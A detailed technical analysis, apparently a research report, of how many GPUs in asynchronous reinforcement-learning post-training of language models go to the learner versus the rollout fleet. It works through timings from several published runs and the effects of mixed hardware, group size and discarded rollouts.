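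### One run worked through

Yao and He, of Snowflake AI Research, trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. It also has a 51-billion-parameter lookup table, which stays frozen. They trained the model on software-engineering problems in which the agent reads a repository, runs commands and edits code in a sandbox.

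The run used four machines with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. One machine was the learner. The other three ran six engines of four GPUs each and kept 672 rollouts in progress. The run was not spread out, since all four machines shared a network of 3.2 terabits per second per machine, but the work divides the same way as in a scattered run. A rollout could have up to 131,072 tokens, and the median was 29,000. Each update trained on about 1,026 rollouts, after the system discarded others with no learning signal.

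Yao and He report averages over eleven updates, after the start-up effects had passed:

| Part of the iteration | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | 964 |
| Data loading | 10 |
| Optimizer step | 12 |
| Sending new weights to the fleet | 19 |
| All learner work, with small items not listed | 1,013 |
| Waiting for rollouts | 331 |
| Whole iteration | 1,344 |

The learner's allocated share is 8 / 32, or 25 per cent. Per iteration, the learner worked for 8 × 1,013 = 8,104 GPU-seconds and the fleet for 24 × 1,344 = 32,256, so the learner's busy share is 8,104 / 40,360, or 20 per cent. The busy share was 22 per cent in the update with the shortest wait (186 seconds) and 16 per cent in the one with the longest (702 seconds).

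The learner's allocated and busy shares can be much further apart. In Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, the learner and the fleet had 128 GPUs each, but the learner waited 74 per cent of the time. Its allocated share was 50 per cent and its busy share was about 21 per cent.

A balanced version of Yao and He's run would give the learner 20 per cent of the GPUs, or 6.4 of the 32. Since machines come with eight GPUs, the practical way to reach that share is to add a fourth rollout machine, which would give the learner 8 GPUs out of 40. The rollout fleet's 32,256 GPU-seconds of work would then take 1,008 seconds, almost exactly as long as the learner's work, and each iteration would be about a quarter shorter.

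The balance formula works when both rates count the same thing, and the safest unit is whole updates. Yao and He's learner processed 4,737 tokens per second per GPU during its forward and backward passes, and the fleet generated about 710. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives 710 / (710 + 4,737), or 13 per cent, which is too low because they count different sets of tokens. The fleet generated about 23 million tokens per update, but the learner trained on about 36.5 million, because it also processed the prompts and tool output that the model had only read.

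#### Estimating the FLOP share

Yao and He count 48.4 billion operations per trained token, including activation recomputation but not attention. That is about eight operations for each of the 6 billion active parameters. An update on 36.5 million tokens therefore takes about 1.77 × 10^18 operations.

The paper gives no matching total for the fleet, so I estimate one from its other figures. The fleet generated 17,100 tokens per second, or about 23 million per iteration. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 12 billion operations, for a fleet total of about 2.8 × 10^17 per iteration. By this estimate, the learner did 86 per cent of the arithmetic.

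The true figure is lower, because this count leaves out some of the fleet's work. Its engines used speculative decoding with a setting, MTP3, whose name implies three guesses per pass. Each pass would then process four tokens, of which the engine kept 2.55 on average. The fleet also runs prefill on every prompt and tool reply at least once. At each new turn, the engine receives the whole history of the rollout again and recomputes any part that is no longer in the cache. Yao and He's engines reused cached results for 85 per cent of prompt tokens and computed the other 15 per cent.

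That 15 per cent depends on the number of turns, since each turn resends the history. *RollArt* gives 30 to 50 turns for SWE-bench, a standard set of software-engineering tasks, while Chen and colleagues saw an average of 12 tool calls in one of their coding runs. The table assumes that a rollout ends at about 35,600 tokens, the average in the trained batches, and that it grows by the same amount each turn.

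| Work counted for the fleet | Fleet's operations per update (billion billion) | Learner's FLOP share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 0.28 | 86% |
| Tokens written and rejected guesses | 0.43 | 80% |
| The same, with each prompt and tool reply read once | 0.75 | 70% |
| The same, with 15% of the history recomputed over 20 turns | 1.3 | 57% |
| The same, with 15% of the history recomputed over 40 turns | 2.2 | 44% |

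The learner did at least four fifths of the arithmetic counting only decoding, and perhaps about half including prefill. The FLOP share is the least certain of the three measures because few developers publish how many tokens their engines had to recompute. Even the lowest estimate in the table is more than twice the learner's busy share.

#### What sets the share

During its forward and backward passes, each learner GPU did about 229 trillion operations per second. Counting only the tokens written, each rollout GPU averaged about 8.6 trillion, or 27 times less. That ratio links the arithmetic to the GPU time:

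busy share ≈ k·r / (k·r + e)

Here k is the learner's work per trained token, measured in forward passes, r is the number of trained tokens for each token the fleet generates, and e is how many times more arithmetic a learner GPU does per second than a rollout GPU. With k = 4, r = 1.6 and e = 27, the learner's share is 19 per cent. The missing percentage point is the time the learner spends loading data, updating the weights and sending them out. Adding a forward pass, for instance to recompute log-probabilities, makes k = 5 and raises the share to 23 per cent.

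The ratio e depends on the software and the workload as much as on the chips. Yao and He's first full-size versions of the learner spent most of their time copying data between the GPUs and the machine's main memory. They estimate that their finished learner is 7.4 to 10.4 times as fast as an unoptimised one. The lower figure comes from a controlled test on a small version of the model, and the higher one compares runs with different settings. With the slower learner and the same fleet, the busy share would have been between 65 and 72 per cent. A developer using ordinary open-source software could therefore reach the opposite conclusion, that most of this run has to stay in one place.

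Improvements to the fleet, by contrast, raise the learner's share of compute. When Yao and He replayed recorded rollouts through the same type of engine, it generated 1,091 tokens per second per GPU. The live run generated about 710, with about a third of its rollouts waiting for a command to finish at any moment. If the live fleet matched the replay's speed, it would need about two thirds of the GPU time, and the balanced learner share would rise from 20 to 28 per cent.

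### Choosing a share

An engineer who needs power for the learner, or a regulator who wants to know how large the biggest cluster is, needs the learner's share of GPUs. The allocated share describes the run as built. In Yao and He's run, 8 of the 32 GPUs were in the machine that could not be split up. The busy share shows how far a developer could shrink that part by adjusting how GPUs are divided between the learner and the rest of the run, without slowing the run per GPU. It is also better for comparing runs, because a learner that waits 74 per cent of the time has a large allocated share for reasons that have little to do with the work it needs to do.

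The learner's share of FLOPs is useful for a rule that counts operations, such as a threshold on total training compute, but it is a bad guide to how much of the run has to be in one building. In this run, 25 per cent of the GPUs have to be in one building, but someone who saw an estimated FLOP share of 70 or 80 per cent might conclude that most of the run does.

Some runs don't allocate a separate share of GPUs to the learner. *CTRL* (2026) runs part of the learner and part of the rollout fleet on every GPU at the same time. On eight H100s, this was 1.10 times as fast as splitting the GPUs four and four, and 1.42 times as fast as splitting them six and two. One could still calculate the learner's share of FLOPs and estimate GPU time for each side. But because the learner runs on every GPU, all of them need the fast network, and the run can't be spread out.

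### Mixed GPU types

The calculations so far treat all GPUs as identical. Developers who spread their GPUs across sites have a reason to use different types, because generation and training place different demands on a chip. Nvidia's H20 has more memory bandwidth than its H800 (4 TB per second against 3.35, in *RollArt*'s figures) but only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed. The H20 is also much cheaper to rent, at $1.85 an hour against $5.28 for the H800 in the prices Yan and colleagues use.

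They measured the cost per generated token and per trained token on each type of GPU when training small models on mathematics problems. Generating a token on the H20 cost about 37 per cent as much as on the H800, while training on a token on the H800 cost about 32 per cent as much as on the H20. If the learner trains once on each generated token, these costs give the balanced shares in the next table. The last two rows describe a cluster with H800s in the learner and H20s in the fleet.

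| Hardware | Learner's share, 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 only | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| H20 only | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| H800 learner and H20 fleet, by cost | 45% | 42% | 44% |
| H800 learner and H20 fleet, by number of GPUs | 22% | 20% | 21% |

The learner's share for the same workload can range from 20 to 71 per cent, depending on the chips. With H20s alone, the learner needs most of the cluster because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. In the mixed cluster, the learner accounts for a fifth of the GPUs but more than two fifths of the budget.

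One of Yan and colleagues' tests supports the figures for mixed clusters. A mixed cluster of 32 GPUs, renting for $86.64 an hour, roughly matched the throughput of 24 H800s that cost $126.72. At their prices, $86.64 is exactly the rent for eight H800s and 24 H20s. If the H800s did all the training, the learner had 25 per cent of the GPUs and 49 per cent of the cost, both a little above the balance. The estimates are less reliable for total cost, because they imply that the mixed cluster should deliver about twice as much per dollar as H800s alone, but in tests at equal budgets mixed clusters delivered 1.31 to 1.50 times as much. The slow link between the two types of machine explains part of the difference. Sending new weights took 13.5 per cent of the time in the mixed clusters, against 1.9 per cent on H800s alone.

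The choice of chip is less obvious for coding agents and other tasks with many turns, because the fleet does a lot of prefill, which needs fast arithmetic. *RollArt* compared two H800s with six H20s, which together cost about the same as the two H800s. On a game with many short turns, rollouts on the H800s took as little as 53% of the time they took on the H20s. On mathematics problems with long answers and few turns, rollouts on the H20s took between 49% and 79% of the time they took on the H800s.

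*RollArt* also tested three fleets of nearly equal cost alongside the same learner of 32 H800s. The fastest was a mix that sent mathematics and game tasks to H20s and kept tasks with heavy prefill on H800s. It shortened each step by a factor of 1.12 to 1.37 compared with H800s alone, and by 1.30 to 1.68 compared with H20s alone. The learner's share of these runs depends on the unit:

| Rollout fleet | Learner's share of GPUs | Share of cost | Share of peak arithmetic |
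|---|---|---|---|
| 72 H800 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 208 H20 | 13% | 30% | 51% |
| 64 H800 and 24 H20 | 27% | 31% | 32% |

Replacing the other H800s with H20s more than halves the learner's share of the GPUs, but the largest site still has to hold the same 32 H800s and supply the same power. The learner's share of peak arithmetic, however, rises from 31 to 51 per cent. That assumes the version of the H800 in *RollArt*, which is rated at 989.5 trillion operations per second. With the version Yan and colleagues list, rated at 756 trillion, the share would rise to 44 per cent.

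When a run uses mixed hardware, the learner's percentage of GPUs is a poor measure of how concentrated the run is. The power needed at the largest site is the number of learner GPUs of each type multiplied by that type's power draw, summed over all types. The same sum for the fleet gives the power that can be located elsewhere.

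## Learner shares in published training runs

Few developers publish timings as detailed as Yao and He's. More publish only the number of GPUs on each side, which gives the allocated share but not the busy share.

### The published splits

Beam's run is the largest with a known split between learner and rollout GPUs. Reflection AI ran asynchronous RL on 10.5K Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. The learner reportedly used 1,920 GPUs, or 18 per cent of the total, and the rollout fleet used 8,576.

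In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 106 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software engineering. They used 60 machines with eight H200 GPUs each, 16 for the learner and 44 for the fleet, a ratio they chose to get the best throughput. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab trained an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard. They split 64 machines of the same kind evenly between the learner and the fleet. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller setup in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, where they trained a model of 16 billion parameters on AMD GPUs. Each of their RL runs used three eight-GPU machines, one for the learner and two for the fleet.

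Chen and colleagues measured waiting times in four experiments, each of which trained an open model as a programming agent that edits code in a sandbox. The models were GLM-5 and two versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and each experiment used one of three open-source RL libraries, Prime RL, verl or slime. Jaghouar and colleagues report a training-to-inference compute ratio of about 1:4 for INTELLECT-2, which volunteers could join and leave during the run.

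The dates in the table are publication dates, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Date | Model (active parameters) | Task | Learner GPUs | Rollout GPUs | Allocated share | Learner waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32B | Mathematics and code | – | – | About 20% of compute | Almost none |
| INTELLECT-3 | Dec 2025 | 106B (12B) | Mixed reasoning and agent tasks | 128 | 352 | 27% | – |
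| Qwen3 on Prime RL | June 2026 | 235B (22B) | Programming agent | 64 | 192 | 25% | 30% |
| GLM-5 on Prime RL | June 2026 | GLM-5 | Programming agent | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen3 on verl | June 2026 | 235B (22B) | Programming agent | 32, later 48 | 24 | 57%, later 67% | 30–60% |
| Qwen3 on slime | June 2026 | 235B (22B) | Programming agent | 32 | 64 | 33% | 60% |
| Qwen-CUA | Aug 2026 | 397B (17B) | Computer use | 256 | 256 | 50% | – |
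| Instella-MoE | Sept 2026 | 16B (2.8B) | Instruction following, then distillation | 8 | 16 | 33% | – |
| Beam | Nov 2026 | 501B (23B) | Coding, reasoning and agent tasks | 1,920 | 8,576 | 18% | – |

Some developers describe the split without numbers. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter programming model at JetBrains with a small group of training machines and a larger group of inference machines, so the learner used less than half of the machines. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage, 2026), on a 250-billion-parameter model, also describes separate pools of GPUs for training and generation.

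The size of a run does not predict the learner's share. INTELLECT-3 used 480 GPUs and Qwen-CUA used 512 of the same type, yet Qwen-CUA gave its learner nearly twice the share. One likely reason is how it handles long rollouts. Screenshots from a computer session can fill the learner's context, so the system cuts each rollout into overlapping slices, one for every ten turns. Each slice repeats the task and the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. A rollout that reaches the 100-turn limit produces about ten slices, and the learner processes the repeated text in each one, although the fleet generated it only once.

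### Correcting for idle learners

If a learner has an allocated share a and waits for a fraction w of the time, and the fleet works throughout, then

busy share = a(1 − w) / (1 − a·w)

This is the earlier busy-share formula, written in terms of the split and the waiting time.

In Chen and colleagues' run of Qwen3 on Prime RL, the learner spent part of each update waiting for rollouts. Each update trained on 512 rollouts. The learner could process 2.75 rollouts per second, so it needed 186 seconds per update, but the fleet delivered only 1.95 per second, so each batch took 263 seconds to arrive. The learner was therefore idle for 77 seconds of each update, or 29 per cent, which agrees with the 30 per cent that Chen and colleagues report. Its 64 GPUs did the work of about 45 fully busy ones. Counting those 45 alongside the fleet's 192 GPUs gives the learner a busy share of 19 per cent, compared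 with an allocated share of 25 per cent.

The next table applies the same correction to all four experiments. The last column shows how many rollout GPUs would have kept the learner busy if their output grew in proportion to their number.

| Run | Learner GPUs, less waiting | Rollout GPUs | Allocated share | Busy share | Rollout GPUs needed to end the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 on Prime RL | 45 | 192 | 25% | 19% | 274 |
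| GLM-5 on Prime RL | 33 | 128 | 50% | 21% | 492 |
| Qwen3 on slime | 13 | 64 | 33% | 17% | 160 |
| Qwen3 on verl, 32 learner GPUs | 13–22 | 24 | 57% | 35–48% | 34–60 |
| Qwen3 on verl, 48 learner GPUs | 19–34 | 24 | 67% | 44–58% | 34–60 |

It is reasonable to assume that throughput grows in proportion to the number of inference machines, provided the software distributes the work suitably. When Senghaas and colleagues added inference machines for INTELLECT-3 using the standard multi-machine setup, throughput soon levelled off. After they made each machine an independent server and spread the requests among them, throughput grew linearly.

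Three of the runs had allocated shares between 25 and 50 per cent, but their busy shares were all between 17 and 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent in Yao and He's run. This suggests that much of the variation in allocated shares comes from how well developers matched the learner to the fleet, and that the underlying work varies less. GLM-5's learner, for example, had as many GPUs as its fleet but needed only about a quarter of its GPUs to keep up. The run may not have been able to use so few, because a learner also needs enough memory to hold the model.

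The learner's busy share for GLM-5 depends slightly on whether overhead counts as work. Chen and colleagues put the learner's speed at five times the rate of usable rollouts from the fleet. At that speed, the learner's computation took a fifth of each step and waiting took 74 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent or so was probably overhead, such as sending out new weights. The busy share is 21 per cent if overhead counts as work and 17 per cent if it doesn't.

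The verl run is the exception. Even after the correction, its learner used 35 to 58 per cent of the busy GPU time. The range is wide because Chen and colleagues give the waiting time as 30 to 60 per cent and changed the number of learner GPUs partway through. They don't explain why the learner's share was so much higher than in the other runs. The limit on rollout length was 128,000 tokens, against 32,000 for Qwen3 on Prime RL and slime, which probably gave the learner more text to process for each generated token. But the run also used different chips (GB300s instead of H200s) and different software. The verl fleet generated with 16-bit weights, while the other three used faster 8-bit weights, which should have lowered the learner's share because generation would take more time per token.

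The correction also tends to understate the learner's share when the fleet is inefficient, because it counts all the fleet's time as work. In the verl run, sandboxes failed to start when Chen and colleagues tried 960 rollouts at once. They cut this to 96, or four per rollout GPU, and found that the fleet ran inefficiently. Later stages used 256 and then 360. With more rollouts per GPU from the start, the fleet would have needed less GPU time for the same output, and the learner's share would have been larger.

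The slime run's software interrupted unfinished rollouts whenever a batch was full or new weights arrived, and it deleted their KV caches, so the engine had to process each rollout's whole history again when it resumed. Software that kept the caches would have avoided that work, so here too the learner's share would probably be higher than the reported 17 per cent in a more efficient system.

### What INTELLECT-2's 4.5× ratio measures

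Jaghouar and colleagues report two figures for INTELLECT-2. In their results, they give a training-to-inference FLOP ratio of 4.5×, which, taken literally, means that training used 4.5 times as many FLOPs as inference. But they add that the volunteers' machines spent significantly more compute than the training side, and in their discussion they give a training-to-inference compute ratio of about 1:4. They don't explain how they counted.

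For each update, the volunteers generated 4,096 rollouts, and the learner trained on the same number. Each trained token took the equivalent of five forward passes, including recomputing activations and log-probabilities, while each generated token took one, so the learner did about five times as much arithmetic as the fleet. For the ratio to mean that the fleet did 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the learner, the fleet would have had to generate more than 22 tokens for every token the learner trained on. The published batch sizes show no sign of that much waste.

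The 4.5× figure is close to the expected five, so it could be a correct count of operations. In that case, the learner would have done 82 per cent of the arithmetic while the volunteers supplied most of the hardware, much as in Yao and He's run.

It seems more likely, however, that Jaghouar and colleagues wrote the ratio the wrong way round and that 4.5 measures hardware. They may have multiplied each GPU's rated speed by the time it ran, a natural way to add up different GPUs. The 1:4 in their discussion would then be the same ratio, rounded. The learner's share would be 18 per cent at 1:4.5 and 20 per cent at 1:4, so about a fifth of the hardware is a reasonable estimate. Because this is a share of hardware, it does not belong in a table of FLOP shares.

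How long INTELLECT-2's learner waited for rollouts is also uncertain. The run had two main experiments, one with short target lengths for the model's reasoning and one with longer targets. With short targets, the learner took about 22 minutes per update, and enough verified rollouts for a batch were ready about 22 minutes after the fleet received new weights. With longer targets, the learner took about 21 minutes and the rollouts about 29. If batches had arrived only every 29 minutes, the learner would have waited 28 per cent of the time, and its 18 per cent share of the hardware would have become a busy share of 14 per cent. But Jaghouar and colleagues report almost no idle time in either experiment. That is possible because the volunteers could keep generating rollouts with older weights while new ones were on their way, so batches may have arrived more often than every 29 minutes.

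### Runs without a waiting time

The table below shows what the busy share would have been for Beam, INTELLECT-3, Qwen-CUA and the asynchronous stage of Instella-MoE if the learner had waited as long as it did in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

| Run | No waiting | 30% waiting | 60% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Instella-MoE | 33% | 26% | 17% |
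| Qwen-CUA | 50% | 41% | 29% |

INTELLECT-3 probably belongs near the left of the table, because its developers tuned the split for throughput, and a learner that waits 60 per cent of the time is a sign of poor tuning. There is no such clue for the other runs. The busy share can exceed the allocated share when the fleet has to wait for the learner, so the allocated share isn't a strict upper limit.

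INTELLECT-3 also shows how much one software feature can change the learner's busy share. Its engines load new weights mid-rollout, as in *PipelineRL*, and start a new rollout as soon as another finishes. An update took about 1,500 seconds. Senghaas and colleagues found that an update took more than twice as long without mid-rollout weight loading, because the engines ran much less efficiently. The learner's work fits within 1,500 seconds, so in the slower version the learner would have waited at least half the time, and its busy share would have been at most 15 per cent.

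### When the learner and the fleet take turns

The correction assumes that the fleet generates while the learner trains. Instella-MoE's distillation stage doesn't work that way. Liu and colleagues ran it synchronously because the teacher had to score text from the current version of the student. The GPUs were still in two groups, but each group was idle while the other worked. If the learner works for a fraction t of the time and the fleet for the rest, then

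busy share = L·t / (L·t + R·(1 − t))

where L and R are the numbers of learner and rollout GPUs. With 8 and 16 GPUs and each group working half of the time, the learner's busy share is 33 per cent. The formula for asynchronous runs would give 20 per cent, because it would count the fleet's idle half as work.

In a colocated, or time-shared, setup, the same GPUs alternate between generating and training. Chen and colleagues found that slime was built mainly for this setup and had sparse instructions for asynchronous runs. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the asynchronous post-training of a model with 552 billion parameters, on a system that reportedly uses time-shared GPUs. Such a run has no fixed split of GPUs between generating and training, so there is no allocated learner share to calculate.

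The fraction of time spent on training still gives a busy share. Suppose that 1,000 GPUs train for a quarter of the time and generate rollouts for the rest. The busy share is 25 per cent, but all 1,000 GPUs need the fast network because they all train at once. With separate pools, 250 GPUs could train continuously while 750 generated rollouts elsewhere. If every GPU ran as efficiently as before, this would do the same amount of work with a quarter as many GPUs on the fast network.

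When only some of a system's GPUs switch roles, the important figure is the peak number of GPUs training at once. A monthly total or an average number of training GPUs might not show a short period when most of the cluster acted as the learner.

Time-sharing requires moving data in and out of GPU memory, which may limit how often GPUs switch between jobs. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a small version of this problem in distillation. If a teacher model shares GPUs with the student, then at every step the system has to move the student out of GPU memory, run the teacher, bring the student back and train. A full learner has more to move. Its optimizer data typically takes 12 bytes per parameter, which is 6.6 TB for a model with 552 billion parameters, in addition to the weights.

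### How representative the splits are

Developers divide GPUs by whole machines, which can determine the learner's share in small runs. Instella-MoE used three machines, so if each had one role, the learner's share could only be 33 or 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues used the same split for an asynchronous stage that trained on verifiable rewards and a synchronous stage that distilled from two teachers. Two such different workloads are unlikely to have both needed exactly a third of the GPUs for training. In a run the size of Beam's, one eight-GPU machine would be less than a tenth of a per cent of the GPUs, so rounding to whole machines hardly matters.

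Most of these figures also describe a single split for a whole run. Kojic and colleagues divided their cluster at launch and kept that division until the end, but the workload changes during training. In Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51, and the model's responses at each turn roughly tripled in length. The fleet's work grew throughout, so the 74 per cent waiting time is an average over a changing balance. Senghaas and colleagues also found that rollouts grew longer during training. A split that suits the first update may therefore leave the learner idle much later, while one chosen for the end of the run may give the fleet too little to do at the start.

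Long runs would show this drift more clearly, but the runs with measured waiting times were probably short. Chen and colleagues describe events at steps 9 and 17 of their experiments, while Qwen-CUA ran for 1,000 updates over about five days and the instruction-following stage of Instella-MoE ran for 1,400 steps. Early steps can be unusual because short rollouts finish first in an asynchronous run. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes generating several batches in advance so that long rollouts have time to reach the learner before training starts.

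Chen and colleagues set out to study what happens when the learner and the fleet are poorly matched, and they used libraries that they were still learning to configure. Their waiting times are therefore probably longer than in a run that a developer has paid to tune. The developers of INTELLECT-3 and Beam had stronger reasons to keep expensive learners busy, but their waiting times are missing. The correction is therefore best supported where idle learners are most likely, and the high waiting times of June 2026 shouldn't be applied to large production runs without other evidence.

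The published splits don't always count every GPU. Kojic and colleagues ran their checks, including a model that judged free-form answers, on a separate cluster. INTELLECT-3 also used a 7-billion-parameter judge to re-examine mathematics answers that a simpler check had marked wrong. If the fleet's total leaves out the GPUs for such judges, the learner's share of the run is lower than the split suggests. The difference is probably small for a 7-billion-parameter judge that sees only some of the answers, but it could be significant when a large model judges every rollout.

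None of the runs in the table comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Liu and colleagues point out that the training methods behind these companies' models remain opaque. It isn't clear which way their absence biases the sample, because a very efficient learner would reduce the GPUs needed for training, very efficient engines would reduce those needed for generation, and these companies have reasons to invest in both.

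## How group size and discarded rollouts change the share

Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size for GRPO and mention 64 for writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Larger groups might seem to need a larger fleet, but the learner has to train on the extra rollouts too. Let c be the GPU time the learner spends on one rollout, divided by the GPU time the fleet spends generating one. With P prompts and G rollouts for each,

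busy share = c·P·G / (c·P·G + P·G) = c / (c + 1)

Group size doesn't change the share, because doubling it doubles the work of both generating rollouts and training on them. Many runs also fix the number of rollouts per update, so a larger group means fewer prompts. For example, an update on 512 rollouts can use 64 prompts with groups of eight or 32 prompts with groups of 16.

Larger groups raise the learner's share slightly when prompts are long, because the fleet caches the shared prompt and an ordinary learner does not. Group size has a much bigger effect when some rollouts never reach the learner.

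### Groups with no learning signal

How often a group's advantages are all zero depends on the group size and on how hard the prompt is for the model. Suppose that rewards are pass or fail, and that each attempt at a prompt passes with probability p. All G attempts pass with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group gives no signal with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
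|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The probability that a group's attempts all pass or all fail is lowest when the model passes half the time, and a larger group lowers it at every pass rate between 0 and 1. On a prompt that the model solves once in 20 attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success.

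The share of tied groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, depends on how the model's pass rate varies across prompts as well as on its average. If a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 50 per cent and every group is tied. Real prompt sets are partly like this. In *Where Groups Split* (2026), Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems with groups of eight. When they drew prompts at random, between 47 and 63 per cent of the groups were tied.

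The formula applies only to pass/fail rewards. Partial credit breaks many ties, and so does a length penalty, because two correct answers of different lengths then get different rewards.

### Adding discards to the share

A plain GRPO learner processes tied groups along with the rest, at full cost, and gets nothing from them except the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Many systems therefore drop these groups before training. This saves the learner's time, but the fleet has already generated the rollouts. If the learner never trains on a fraction d of the generated rollouts, then

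busy share = c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + 1)

Chen and colleagues call the 1 − d term the acceptance rate.

In Yao and He's coding run, c is about 0.34. From the timings given earlier, the learner used 7.9 GPU-seconds on each rollout it trained on, and the fleet used 23.2 on each rollout it collected. For each update, the fleet collected 1,393 rollouts on average and the learner trained on 1,026 of them, a discard rate of 26 per cent. At that rate, the learner's share is 20 per cent. It would be 25 per cent with no discards and 12 per cent if 60 per cent of rollouts were discarded.

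The next table applies this value of c to the pass rates above, assuming that the learner drops every tied group and trains on all the others.

| Pass rate p | Learner's share, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Larger groups can therefore raise the learner's share when tasks are very easy or very hard for the model. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raises the share from 10 to 25 per cent. Group size makes almost no difference on tasks of medium difficulty.

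This extra work gives the learner little additional signal. One measure of a group's signal is the sum of its squared advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Ellison and colleagues show that this sum averages (G − 1)·p(1 − p) for a group of size G at pass rate p. Groups of 64 therefore provide 12.5 per cent more signal per generated rollout than groups of eight, at any pass rate. But at a pass rate of 0.9, the learner trains on 75 per cent more rollouts for the same number generated. Most of the additional rollouts are successes that would have been in tied groups of eight, and each has only a small advantage in the larger group.

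### What published runs discard

Yao and He's system kept collecting rollouts until at least 1,024 had some signal. It collected 1,249 for the fifth update and 1,584 for the fifteenth, so the discarded fraction rose from 18 to 35 per cent. By the formula, that change alone lowers the learner's share from 22 to 18 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found even more waste in their GLM-5 run, where the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55 per cent of the problems on all 16 attempts in the group, and the system filtered those groups out. If all problems had been equally hard, the model would have had to pass 96 per cent of its attempts to get this result. More likely, it had fully mastered many of the problems and found others much harder.

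Their run of Qwen3 on Prime RL discarded rollouts for another reason. The fleet started more rollouts than the learner needed, a method called oversampling, and dropped the unfinished and failed ones once it had enough. Oversampling avoids waiting for a few very long rollouts, but this run discarded 60 per cent of the rollouts it started.

An abandoned rollout costs less than it would have cost to finish, so the formula needs another term. If an abandoned rollout costs a times as much as a finished one, then

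busy share = c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + (1 − d) + a·d)

With c = 0.34 and d = 0.6, the learner's share is 16 per cent if abandoned rollouts use half as much compute as finished ones (a = 0.5), and 12 per cent if they use the same amount (a = 1). The value of a can exceed one if all rollouts start together and run at the same speed, because those still running at the cutoff are already longer than any that finished. It is lower if the fleet starts new rollouts continuously, because many of the abandoned ones will have only just begun.

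The busy shares measured in these runs already include the effect of discards. Removing that effect gives the share each run would have had if the learner could have used every rollout. The range for the Qwen3 run assumes that an abandoned rollout used between 50% and 100% as much compute as a finished one.

| Run | Rollouts discarded | Reason | Busy share | Busy share without discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
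| Yao and He | 26% | Tied groups | 20% | 25% |
| GLM-5 on Prime RL | At least 55% | Tied groups, all solved | 21% | 37% or more |
| Qwen3 on Prime RL | 60% | Unfinished or failed | 19% | 29–37% |

All three runs had a busy share of about 20 per cent partly because they discarded so many rollouts. With better-matched tasks and less oversampling, the two runs by Chen and colleagues might have used about a third of their GPU time for the learner.

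Jaghouar and colleagues instead expect generation to take most of the compute as models train on harder tasks, because successes will be rarer and only a small part of the generated rollouts will carry a strong signal. INTELLECT-2 also kept sampling until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages, which they call convenient because it gave the volunteers' machines more work.

If group size stays the same, harder tasks do reduce the learner's share of compute. For groups of 16 and c = 0.34, the share falls from 25 per cent at a pass rate of one half to 5 per cent at a pass rate of one in a hundred. But developers can choose their tasks, as Jaghouar and colleagues did. In an early test with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards barely improved until they removed the problems that the model solved more than half the time or less than one time in eight. Between those limits, at most 12 per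 cent of groups of 16 are tied. They used the same model to prepare the data for INTELLECT-2, which trained a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, so many of the remaining problems may have been too easy. Harder tasks move compute towards generation only to the extent that developers don't match them to the model, or don't use larger groups.

### Wasting fewer rollouts

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that selecting useful rollouts after generation can save only the learner's time. To save generation as well, a system has to choose prompts beforehand or stop rollouts early. Dropping rollouts after generation lowers the learner's share, while avoiding the wasted generation raises it, because a smaller fleet can supply the same learner.

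Ellison and colleagues compared several methods on the same mathematics problems with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling discards a tied group and generates another for the same prompt, up to four times. Before the fleet generates anything, another method filters out prompts that look uninformative. Their own method, Aperture, briefly trains the model on 512 prompts, measures the pass rate on every prompt before and after this training, and favours prompts the model has begun to solve some of the time. The last column is an estimate that uses Yao and He's value of c and assumes the learner skips tied groups.

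| Method | Groups generated per update, relative to random choice | Groups with mixed rewards | Final accuracy | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of prompts | 1.00 | 46% | 37.7% | 13% |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.48 | 47% | 38.5% | 14% |
| Filter before generation | 0.90 | 53% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Aperture | 1.02 | 61% | 39.5% | 17% |
| Aperture with dynamic sampling | 1.23 | 63% | 40.1% | 18% |

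Aperture's trial and measurements used additional rollouts equal to 14.7 per cent of the main run's. Counting them lowers its learner share from 17 per cent to between 15 and 16 per cent, so better selection changes the share by only a few points here. Even the best method left more than a third of the groups tied.

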